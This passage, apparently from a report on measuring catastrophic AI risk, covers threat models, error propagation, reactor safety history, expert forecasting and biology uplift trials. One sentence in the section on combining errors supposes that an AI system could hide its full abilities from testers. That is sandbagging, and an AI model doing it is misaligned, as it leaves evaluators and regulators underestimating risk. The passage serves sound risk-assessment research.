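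Ransomware attacks are common, so the researchers could roughly compare their figures with real payments. The ten modeled groups, with 100 criminals in total, would collect about $20 million in ransoms. Scaled up to an assumed 3,000 criminals worldwide, that is $600 million, compared with an outside estimate of $813 million paid in 2024. This is reassuring about the ransoms, but the comparison doesn't cover recovery costs, which make up 80 percent of the modeled damage. It also doesn't test the inputs separately, since twice as many groups each making half as many attempts would collect the same amount.

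The next table shows some of the estimated inputs for the same attack with help from an AI system that matches the best benchmark scores as of October 2025. The estimates came from a language model playing the part of five cybersecurity experts.

| Input | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 3.7 | 12.0 | 57.8 | 16 |
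| Chance of breaking in | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 5.3 |
| Chance of gaining higher privileges | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 5.2 |
| Chance of spreading through the network | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 1.9 |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.28 million | $0.70 million | $1.84 million | 6.6 |

AI assistance raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies. According to the simulated experts, AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline. Removing a range's long upper tail lowers its average even if the most likely value stays the same, so part of the apparent fall in risk came from how the language model set its ranges.

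Nine human experts also estimated the increase in risk for the small-company scenario. Their estimates were much larger, in some comparisons more than ten times as large. The researchers call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

The ransomware damage does not count as a catastrophe under California's definition, because it is spread over many separate attacks. The ransomware model is useful because it shows how the method works on a harm with a historical record. A model of a mass-casualty attack would use the same arithmetic with far less data.

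### How errors combine

Multiplying estimates multiplies their errors. Suppose a path has five steps, each with a true probability of 30 percent, and an analyst estimates 10 percent for each, which is too low by a factor of 3. The true probability of completing the path is about 1 in 400, but the analyst's answer is 1 in 100,000, which is too low by a factor of 3⁵, or 243.

That is the worst case, with all five errors in the same direction. Independent errors partly cancel, because some estimates will be too high and others too low. If the logarithm of each error has a standard deviation of ln 3, so that a factor of 3 is a typical error, then the typical error in the product is

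3^√5 ≈ 12

The exponent is √5 because the variances of independent errors add up, and the standard deviation is the square root of the total.

Real errors are likely to fall between these cases. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI capabilities tend to rise together, so a model that helps attackers write malicious software will probably also help them avoid detection. An analyst who underestimates one kind of help will probably underestimate the other. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the typical error in the five-step product is a factor of 3^√15, or about 70.

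Most current risk models assume that their inputs are independent, partly because accounting for correlations requires many more estimates. Five inputs have ten pairwise correlations, and ten inputs have 45. Some errors could also affect many models at once. If testers fail to bring out an AI system's full abilities, or the system hides them, every risk estimate based on those tests will be too low.

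Adding detail to a threat model doesn't necessarily improve it. An expert who estimates the overall chance that a hacker gets into a network can allow for methods that nobody has listed, but not when estimating one method at a time. The more detailed model may therefore look more precise while leaving out more of what could happen.

### Checks that don't need a catastrophe

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a risk model is meant to help prevent catastrophes, so waiting for catastrophes to validate it would defeat its purpose. The workshop did not settle what should replace outcomes as the test, but it produced several partial checks.

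One way to test part of a threat model is to estimate how much an AI system will help novices with one step of an attack, then run a trial and compare. Murray and colleagues write in the methodology paper that they hope to register such predictions before the trials begin, so that they can't adjust them afterwards. A trial can show that an estimate is wrong, but not that the step belongs on the path to harm or that volunteers in a laboratory resemble attackers who have already completed the earlier steps.

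Even a perfect result for one step may leave the product very uncertain. In the example with five independent errors, learning the exact value of one step reduces the typical error from a factor of 12 to a factor of 9. The gain depends on which step we test. Suppose one of the five is uncertain by a factor of 30 and the others by a factor of 3. The typical error in the product is then a factor of about 57. Measuring one of the better-known steps reduces it to about 49, while measuring the worst one reduces it to 9.

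Sensitivity analysis helps to find that worst step. The analyst changes one input at a time within its plausible range and records how much the answer changes. An error in an input matters little if the answer hardly changes. If a decision would change within the plausible range of one input, it depends on a guess about that input. In the ransomware model, the number of criminal groups varies by a factor of 16 and the chance of spreading through a network by a factor of less than 2, but the chance of spreading is much easier to test in a laboratory. Across all nine cyber models, none of the four main factors accounted for most of the uncertainty, so measuring any one of them would still leave the totals uncertain.

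Sensitivity analysis can't show which value in a range is correct, or whether the range includes the correct value at all. It also covers only the inputs that the analyst thought to include.

Another check is whether a model's conclusions stay the same when different people supply the numbers. One suggestion from the workshop was to use Shapley values, which divide a change in the total among the inputs responsible for it. When the total is a product of its inputs, each input's share can be calculated from the logarithm of the factor by which it grows. Suppose one panel expects AI to double the number of attackers and raise their chance of success by 41 percent. The number of attackers then accounts for two-thirds of the increase. If a second panel expects four times as many attackers and twice the chance of success, the number of attackers again accounts for two-thirds. The panels agree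 on which input matters most, but the first expects total harm to rise by a factor of 2.8 and the second by a factor of 8.

This check can therefore show when a conclusion depends on who took part, but agreement doesn't show that the total is right. In the methodology paper, a language-model estimator gave answers within 3.6 percentage points of each other when it worked from two different benchmarks of the same kind of ability. Murray and colleagues fairly conclude that the estimator is internally consistent, but both answers could still be wrong by a similar amount in the same direction.

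Comparing several independently built models tests their structure as well as their numbers. Differences in the results show which assumptions matter, and Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement should increase confidence. They add that two models might give different estimates of yearly damage but the same answer about which of three safeguards would reduce it most, which may be enough to choose one.

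Agreement between models deserves more confidence when the models are more independent. If two teams consult the same experts and use the same benchmarks, they may share the same mistakes. Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well, and Jackson and colleagues suggest something similar for AI. Forecasters can set these weights because they learn within a day or so whether a forecast was right. AI threat modelers have no comparable way to set them, because no catastrophe has occurred against which to check their predictions.

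Reviewers can also catch errors, and the methodology paper includes a small test of this. The researchers altered three of twelve probabilities, and the written reasons for them, before sending a model to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three, so he was not simply approving whatever he read, although he would be less able to spot an error that his whole profession shares.

Where harms already occur, real outcomes can supplement these checks. If a model predicts that AI will increase cyber damage tenfold and yearly figures don't change, something in the model is probably wrong. The test is imperfect, because AI systems, criminals and defenders all change during the same year. Still, a method that repeatedly failed on ransomware would deserve little trust on biological weapons. Success on ransomware would be less informative, since a method that works with good records may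 fail without them.

### Paths that nobody listed

These checks apply only to the paths in the threat model. The workshop participants themselves raised a more basic objection, that attackers may use a path the model leaves out. The total would then be a lower bound on the risk, which can't show that a system is safe.

Standard risk models often include a "leak" term, an allowance for causes that the modeler has left out. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity, while acknowledging that they have not listed every path. They also chose mostly familiar scenarios, assuming that new kinds of attack would make up only a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That assumption may be reasonable for ransomware but is much weaker for catastrophes, which would be new by definition.

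The usual reply is that a lower bound is still useful. Suppose a regulator will accept a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 and the listed paths add up to 1 in 10,000. The regulator can refuse permission without knowing about any other path. But a low total wouldn't justify granting it. Jackson and colleagues accept this, and say that such estimates are better for comparing safeguards than for assuring safety.

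The reply is partly right, but the total is a lower bound only if the estimates for the listed paths aren't too high, and they may be. The cyber models, for instance, mostly leave out how defenders will respond to AI-assisted attacks, which would tend to exaggerate the damage. Missing paths can also distort comparisons between safeguards. A safeguard that blocks the riskiest listed path will look excellent, but it may achieve almost nothing if attackers can switch to an openly available model that isn't on the list.

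### What happened to the reactor estimates

Nuclear engineers faced the same problems half a century ago. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by Norman Rasmussen, was the first large attempt to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure by breaking the failure into steps. It examined two American reactors using event trees, which start from a fault such as a broken pipe and follow what might happen next, and fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to its possible causes. It concluded that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

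In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method of the Reactor Safety Study but found that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates of accident probabilities. The group could not determine whether the estimates were too high or too low. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979. Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

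American power reactors had probably run for fewer than 500 years in total by then. The chance of a core melt in that time was at most about 2.5 percent if the true rate was 1 in 20,000, and up to 39 percent if it was 1 in 1,000. The accident was therefore strong evidence for the higher rate.

The longer record fits the study's estimate better. The country's water-cooled power reactors have now run for a combined 5,000 years or so with no other core melt. Exactly one core melt in that time is about six times as likely at a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year as at 1 in 1,000. But operators improved their training, control rooms and emergency procedures after the accident, so the later years don't test the estimate for the reactors of 1975.

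The study described how accidents could happen more accurately than it estimated the total risk, and engineers would have done well to rely on those descriptions and ignore the total. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. The study had already identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, at a time when regulators concentrated on large pipe breaks. It also predicted that most core melts would kill few people or none, and the building around the reactor did contain nearly all the radioactive material.

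In 2011, a single tsunami flooded backup generators across the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. The reactors were similar in design to one of the two in the study. Several safeguards that would rarely fail separately all failed within an hour because of a shared cause, much as a group of errors can all be in the same direction.

Reactor modelers had advantages that AI modelers lack. Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates, and a plant may keep the same basic design for decades. Its main failure modes are also few enough to list in advance. Jackson and colleagues note that this doesn't hold for general-purpose AI, which people use in open-ended settings and whose internal workings are hard to inspect. Unlike a valve, a terrorist might also look for the weakest point in a modeler's analysis.

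The nuclear industry could also learn from an accident that killed nobody directly. Stelling and colleagues argue that AI developers may not get such opportunities, because some of the harms they are trying to prevent could be irreversible or global. Even for reactors, half a century of operation has mainly tested the study's estimates for core melts, while its far smaller probabilities for accidents that kill thousands of people at once remain almost untested.

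## Expert judgment and how its accuracy can be checked

Experts supply many of the numbers in a threat model, and some also estimate the risk of a catastrophe directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050. Researchers can't score the 2050 estimate until then, but they can score the people who make such estimates on other questions much sooner.

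### How elicitation works

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probability estimates from experts and combining them. A typical version has five steps:

1. The organizers write a question that names an event, a threshold and a date, so that nobody can argue later about whether the event happened.
2. They choose the experts and give them all the same background material.
3. Each expert privately writes down a probability or a range, with reasons.
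4. A facilitator passes the answers and reasons around, often without names, and the experts revise their estimates.
5. The organizers combine the final answers.

The method of combining experts' estimates can matter as much as the choice of experts. Suppose five experts put a risk at 0.01, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 20 percent. The median is 0.3 percent, but the average is 4.3 percent, almost entirely because of the 20 percent estimate.

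Jackson and colleagues report that good estimates require knowledge of both a field such as virology and how AI systems work in practice, and that few experts have both. The workshop participants considered substituting skilled general forecasters or simulated experts like those in the ransomware model. Simulating experts with language models is cheap but partly circular, since the estimates come from the same kind of system whose danger is in question.

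The usual way to score a forecast is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports estimates by 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters of the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3 percent. If no such epidemic happens, that forecast will score 0.000009, and a rival forecast of 1.5 percent will score 0.000225. But the lower forecast would get the better score 98.5 percent of the time even if the true probability were 1.5 percent. As with safety scores, a few more years without an epidemic would do little to show which figure was right.

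### Weighting experts by their answers to other questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known method of scoring experts on questions other than the ones they were brought in to answer, and described it in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). The organizers mix ten or so "seed" questions from the same field in with the real ones. They know the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the experts don't.

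For each seed question, an expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value, so that the truth should have a 5 percent chance of being below the low one, a 50 percent chance of being below the middle one and a 95 percent chance of being below the high one. These values divide the scale into four parts. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert's true answers fall into the four parts 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the time. Cooke measures the gap between those shares, pᵢ, and the shares that actually occur, sᵢ, as

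D = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

With N seed questions, the calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2ND. This is roughly the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. A second score, the information score, is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff.

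The table applies this to three invented experts who each answer ten seed questions. The cutoff is 0.05, and the information scores are also invented.

| Expert | True answers in each part | Answers outside the low–high range | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 80% |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 20% |
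| C | 4, 1, 2, 3 | 7 | 0.0001 | 2.5 | 0.0002 | 0 |

Suppose experts A, B and C then put the chance of some disaster at 0.2, 3 and 10 percent. With equal weights, the combined estimate is 4.4 percent. With Cooke's weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, it is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 3, or about 0.8 percent. C gets no weight because C gave the narrowest ranges and missed most of the answers.

Ten questions are not many, and the weights are noisy. Because the calibration score is a p-value, even perfectly calibrated experts get scores spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. If two such experts gave equally narrow ranges, about half the time one of them would get at least twice the other's weight by luck.

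In practice, weighting experts by their performance on seed questions still seems to help. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, calculated experts' weights from some of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. But the test questions came from the same sets as the questions used to calculate the weights. No AI catastrophe has occurred to provide a seed question, so the organizers of an elicitation about one must assume that an expert who is well calibrated on, say, laboratory failure rates is also well calibrated on mass-casualty attacks.

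### Predicting a laboratory trial

Researchers could check forecasts against the results of an unusually relevant laboratory trial in 2025. Active Site, a nonprofit, randomly assigned novices to work with the internet alone or with the internet and language models, and tested them on laboratory skills involved in reconstructing a virus. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report asking 77 people, before the results were known, to predict what percentage of each group would complete all three core tasks. Thirty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on many subjects.

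| Median forecast of success | Internet only (%) | Internet and language models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8 | 16 |
| 30 biosecurity experts | Between the other groups | Between the other groups |
| 17 virologists | 30 | 40 |
| All 77 | 12 | 27 |
| Actual result | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Those results correspond to about five successes among 76 people and four among 77, so some of the error could be luck. If the true success rate with the internet alone had been 12 percent, five or fewer successes would still have happened about 9 percent of the time. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for the error in the forecasts for the group with language models. Even if that group's true rate had been the 16 percent superforecasters predicted, four or fewer successes would have happened less than 1 percent of the time. Most forecasters expected the language models to help, but they made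 no measurable difference in this trial.

The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, and the virologists were furthest off. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small, and none of the differences they tested between groups was statistically significant. The ranking also depends on how accuracy is measured. The virologists badly overestimated novices' success rates, but their medians were less wrong about the proportional effect of AI. They expected language models to raise success by a third, from 30 to 40 percent, while the superforecasters expected them to double it.

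The same people also estimated the chance that a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, would cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage in 2028. The median was 0.3 percent, with a quarter of the answers at or below 0.005 percent and a quarter at or above 1 percent. Three months later, 65 of them learned the trial results and answered again. The median fell to 0.2 percent, with 26 people lowering their estimates, 30 keeping them the same and nine raising them.

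The forecasters' estimates also moved closer together, which Parry and colleagues describe as growing consensus. But the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial results, and people who copy a group's middle estimate will converge even if that estimate is wrong.

The forecasters' predictions about future trials are more useful for interpreting a safety score, because they link a test result to a harm. The forecasters imagined a repeat of the trial in 2026 in which 5 percent of the internet group and 25 percent of the language-model group succeeded. Given that fivefold uplift, their median estimate of outbreak risk roughly doubled, from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. With a success rate of 50 percent, it rose to 1.3 percent. They therefore expected risk to rise much less than proportionally with laboratory uplift, presumably because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

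This link is a judgment that nobody has measured, and it doesn't quite match how the forecasters behaved. They had expected a success rate of 27 percent with language models and learned that it was 5 percent. Applying their own link in reverse would have cut the median risk estimate by more than half, but it fell by a third. They may have reasoned, sensibly, that a trial of 2025 models is weak evidence about the models of 2028.

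METR (2025), an organization that tests what AI systems can do, ran a pilot with the Institute using the same kind of question. Eighteen forecasters predicted how fast AI would advance and how it would affect society, given various hypothetical test results. Such questions let people debate what a score would imply before they know it.

### When progress came sooner than experts expected

Experts' record on benchmarks suggests that they underestimate what AI can do, although the trial could suggest the opposite. In the 2025 biosecurity study, most participants thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments until after 2030. The Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

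A larger check comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four of those concerned AI benchmarks or competitions, and the table shows the probability each group gave the actual outcome.

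| Outcome | Superforecasters (%) | Experts in the field (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2 | 25 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |

The forecasters were too optimistic about at least one technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

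More recent forecasts of AI test scores have often been too low as well. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. A model reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than predicted. But a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the difference between 14 and 33 percent is about three problems.

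In spring 2026 the panel predicted the length of the longest programming tasks that AI would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year, where length is the time human experts need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

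Forecasters do not always underestimate benchmark results. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the organizers say that the combined forecasts in their 2025 survey were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI.

The errors run in both directions, so a simple correction such as doubling every estimate would not work. They may still follow a pattern. Forecasters tended to underestimate scores on tests that a computer can take, and in the one trial they overestimated how much language models would help people working with their hands. Someone who expected test scores to match practical help would make both mistakes.

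The Institute's two biology studies produced forecasts that seem inconsistent. In the first, the median expert said that if AI matched the virologists on the troubleshooting test, the yearly epidemic risk in 2028 would be 1.5 percent instead of 0.3 percent. That condition had been true since April 2025. Months later, the 77 forecasters for the Active Site trial gave a median first estimate of 0.3 percent for a slightly broader event in 2028. The panels were different, and some of the later forecasters may not have known about o3's result. But if the first panel was right about how much that result would raise the risk, the second panel's estimate should have been much higher.

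### From short-range accuracy to catastrophe

If nobody can score a catastrophe forecast, perhaps we should trust the people who do best on questions with answers. That argument needs four premises:

1. People who forecast well on some questions tend to forecast well on others.
2. Their advantage lasts when the event is decades away.
3. Their advantage extends to very unlikely events.
4. Their advantage extends to events unlike any they have been scored on.

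There is good evidence that forecasting is a skill, at least for similar questions. In the tournament, members of the public scored far below both the experts and the superforecasters. But individual experts and superforecasters did not beat simple forecasts of either no change or a continuation of the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than most individuals but did not beat the trend forecast. The best group varied by subject, with superforecasters ahead of specialists on the laboratory trial and behind them on AI benchmarks.

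There is less evidence about longer periods. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well as ordinary forecasters did at 60 days. Skilled forecasters can therefore predict further ahead, but everyone's accuracy declines as the period lengthens, and 300 days is much shorter than the time until 2100. The tournament's next batch of questions resolves in 2030, which will test forecasts made eight years ahead.

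Forecasting skill is hardest to measure for very unlikely events. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published by AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare two imaginary forecasters. The first always gives the true probability, and the second does the same except that it never goes below 1 percent. The second would therefore overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. If the two answered different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, each would need to answer on the order of a hundred million before the first was 95 percent likely to have the better score under a standard logarithmic scoring rule. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect the exaggeration.

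The number of questions needed depends mostly on which ones are chosen, so that conclusion is too strong. If the two forecasters answer the same questions, much of the luck cancels out and about 100,000 questions are enough. If every question also has a true probability below 1 percent, the only range in which the two disagree, about 1,000 are enough. The rule of three gives a simpler check. If someone gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, the forecasts were probably too high.

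The same check would take about 1,000 events for forecasts of 0.3 percent, the median forecast for an outbreak, and about 3 million events for forecasts of one in a million. So the objection holds for the smallest risks but not for the probabilities that forecasters give most often.

Answering a thousand questions is a lot of work for a person, but AI forecasters could do it in bulk. In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition, for the first time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) now collects weekly forecasts of catastrophic risks from several language models. But their skill may not transfer to every type of question. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, the kind that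 link a test result to a risk.

Even a perfect record on a thousand rare events would not test the fourth premise. Most rare events that happen often enough to score, such as a particular minister resigning this week, have a history from which a forecaster can calculate a rate, but AI catastrophes have no such history. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to an expert on elections who predicts that aliens will land within a year. The expert's record on elections gives us no reason to believe the prediction about aliens.

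The tournament data don't solve this problem. The Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risks. Short-range accuracy can't settle a dispute between optimists and pessimists if both groups are equally accurate, though the accurate forecasters could still be right about catastrophe. The Active Site study was only slightly more helpful. The 15 people who forecast the trial best gave a median estimate of 0.18 percent for the risk of an outbreak, compared with 0.3 percent for all forecasters, and a quarter of those 15 still estimated it at about 0.7 percent or more.

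### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They say a forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, deriving it from a reliable theory, or appealing to personal judgment. Car insurers can use records of past accidents, and astronomers can use thousands of small asteroid impacts and a physical theory that connects them to large ones. Forecasters of human extinction from AI have neither similar past events nor a reliable theory, so they have to rely on judgment, and their estimates differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it at nearly zero.

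Narayanan and Kapoor object on grounds of legitimacy as well as accuracy. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation a reasonable skeptic could accept, and that "forecasters said 3 percent" doesn't meet that standard. They don't object to forecasting benchmark results or economic effects, where track records are informative.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks, and a logarithmic score penalizes a forecaster without limit for calling something impossible that then happens. They conclude that uncertain forecasters should report the high end of their range. This conclusion seems wrong, because someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or one in a million gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5 percent. That average is also the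 right figure for calculating expected losses, so it isn't inflated.

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replies that probabilities for rare and distant events can be useful for policy. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, adds that stated probabilities make it possible to hold people accountable for their predictions about AI progress and can complement scenario planning. The accountability point is fair, but it applies best to forecasts of progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor already accept.

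Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. In a comment on AI Snake Oil, a reader, Aryeh Englander, asks how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander thinks policies should also help if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom, which is a reasonable political principle but doesn't make inaction safe.

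Analysts can reason about the risk without relying on a single probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available, and recommends additional tools for handling uncertainty that don't require a probability. Another option is to work out how high the risk would have to be for a policy to be worthwhile, and then check whether expert estimates fall on both sides of that threshold.

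Suppose a safeguard would halve the yearly chance of an outbreak that costs $1 trillion. If the safeguard costs $10 million a year, it pays for itself when the yearly risk is above 0.002 percent, and at least three-quarters of the 77 forecasters in the Active Site study initially gave a higher figure. If it costs $20 billion a year, the risk would have to exceed 4 percent, and at least three-quarters gave a lower figure. The forecasters' disagreement matters for safeguards with costs in between. A safeguard that costs $1 billion a year breaks even at a risk of 0.2 percent, which was the forecasters' median after they saw the trial results.

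## Proxy tasks and their link to real-world harm

The forecasters who predicted the results of the Active Site trial had to guess how much a gain in laboratory skill would raise the risk of an outbreak, because nobody has measured it. Most catastrophic-risk scores depend on a similar guess. Testers can't ask volunteers to attempt a mass killing, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe substitutes such as answering virology questions or growing harmless cells.

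Medical researchers call this kind of stand-in a surrogate endpoint. A trial may need thousands of patients and several years to show whether a drug prevents deaths, but only a few weeks to show whether it lowers blood pressure. If drugs that lower blood pressure also reliably prevent deaths, the short trial is enough.

### A surrogate that improved while patients died

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats were more likely to die than those with few. Some drugs suppressed the irregular beats, and doctors prescribed them believing this would also save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that belief. Researchers first gave patients a drug, then randomly assigned those whose irregular beats it suppressed to keep taking it or switch to a placebo.

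Encainide and flecainide suppressed patients' irregular heartbeats but more than doubled their death rate. In results published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on a matching placebo.

The irregular beats really were a sign of danger, but the drugs also affected the heart in other ways, and could themselves set off a fatal rhythm. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice had described what a surrogate needs beyond a correlation with the outcome. If T is the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment, his main criterion is

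P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

The surrogate has to capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, so once we know a patient's surrogate reading, learning which treatment the patient received should not change our prediction of that outcome.

The next table uses invented figures to show how a surrogate can fail this test.

| | Patients with few irregular beats | Deaths among those with few | Deaths among those with many | Deaths overall |
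|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 20% | 2% | 5% | 4.4% |
| Drug that meets the criterion | 80% | 2% | 5% | 2.6% |
| Drug with a separate harmful effect | 80% | 7% | 10% | 7.6% |

In every row, patients with few irregular beats die less often than patients with many. Someone who checked only that correlation would find the surrogate equally convincing for both drugs, even though one reduces deaths and the other increases them.

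In a weapons test, the treatment is access to an AI model, the surrogate is success at the proxy task, and the outcome is an attack. Prentice's criterion requires that the model affect the chance of an attack only through the skill that the task measures. The criterion would fail if the model also helped an attacker avoid the police, which would make it more dangerous than the laboratory task suggests. It would also fail if the attacker's conversations with the model alerted the developer, which would make the model less dangerous than the task suggests.

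Medical researchers can find such failures because they eventually observe the outcome, such as the 89 deaths recorded in CAST. They often pool many trials and check whether the drugs that improved the surrogate most also prevented the most deaths. Researchers who study AI-assisted attacks can't make this check because they have no outcomes to pool.

### Approving a drug that nobody can test on patients

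Drug regulators sometimes face the same gap. Nobody may infect volunteers with smallpox or poison them with nerve gas to see whether a treatment works. For such cases the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced the Animal Rule in 2002, which lets it approve a drug on evidence from animals when human trials of its effectiveness would be unethical or infeasible. The company must still test the drug's safety in people. The animal evidence has to meet four conditions:

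1. Scientists understand reasonably well how the disease or poison does harm and how the drug prevents it.
2. The drug works in more than one species whose response should predict the human one, or in a single species that scientists have studied especially well.
3. The animal study measures something clearly related to the benefit people want, usually survival.
4. The data allow the company to choose an effective human dose.

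The company must also study the drug in patients if an outbreak or attack ever makes that possible.

Even good animal evidence can fail to predict how well a drug works in people. The FDA approved tecovirimat for smallpox in 2018 because it helped monkeys survive infection with the mpox virus and rabbits survive infection with a related virus. In two later trials in people with mpox, the drug did not heal skin lesions faster than a placebo, so survival in monkeys did not predict faster recovery in people with the same disease. The drug might still save smallpox patients, since smallpox is far deadlier than the mpox in those trials and the animals received treatment soon after infection.

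Proxy tests for AI are further from the outcome than these animal studies are. A written test doesn't measure anything like survival, and the path from an AI model to an attack is less well understood than the course of smallpox. Repeating a test with different kinds of people and tasks before relying on it would be a useful equivalent of the rule's requirement for a second species.

### Written tests and novices at a computer

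For biological weapons, the cheapest proxy is a written test. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading experts averaged 22 percent on portions of it, while the latest models scored 55 to 61 percent without human help. These scores measure what a model can answer, but an attacker would also have to ask useful questions and notice wrong answers.

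In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this ability novices can use at a computer. The researchers, mostly from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, gave tasks from eight benchmarks to people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

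Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95 percent interval of 2.63 to 6.87. That interval is for an odds ratio, and the 4.16 appears to be one too. Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Accuracy itself rose roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. If accuracy without AI is 5 percent, the interval corresponds to 12 to 27 percent accuracy with it.

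On the virology test, novices scored 28 percent with AI and 5 percent without. The novices with AI outscored the experts, who got 22 percent, but the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

A model's own score poorly predicted how well novices did with it. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49 percent and novices with AI scored 25 percent. On a test about human pathogens, both scored 41 percent. On a set of very hard questions from many subjects, novices with AI scored 28 percent and the best model alone scored 21 percent.

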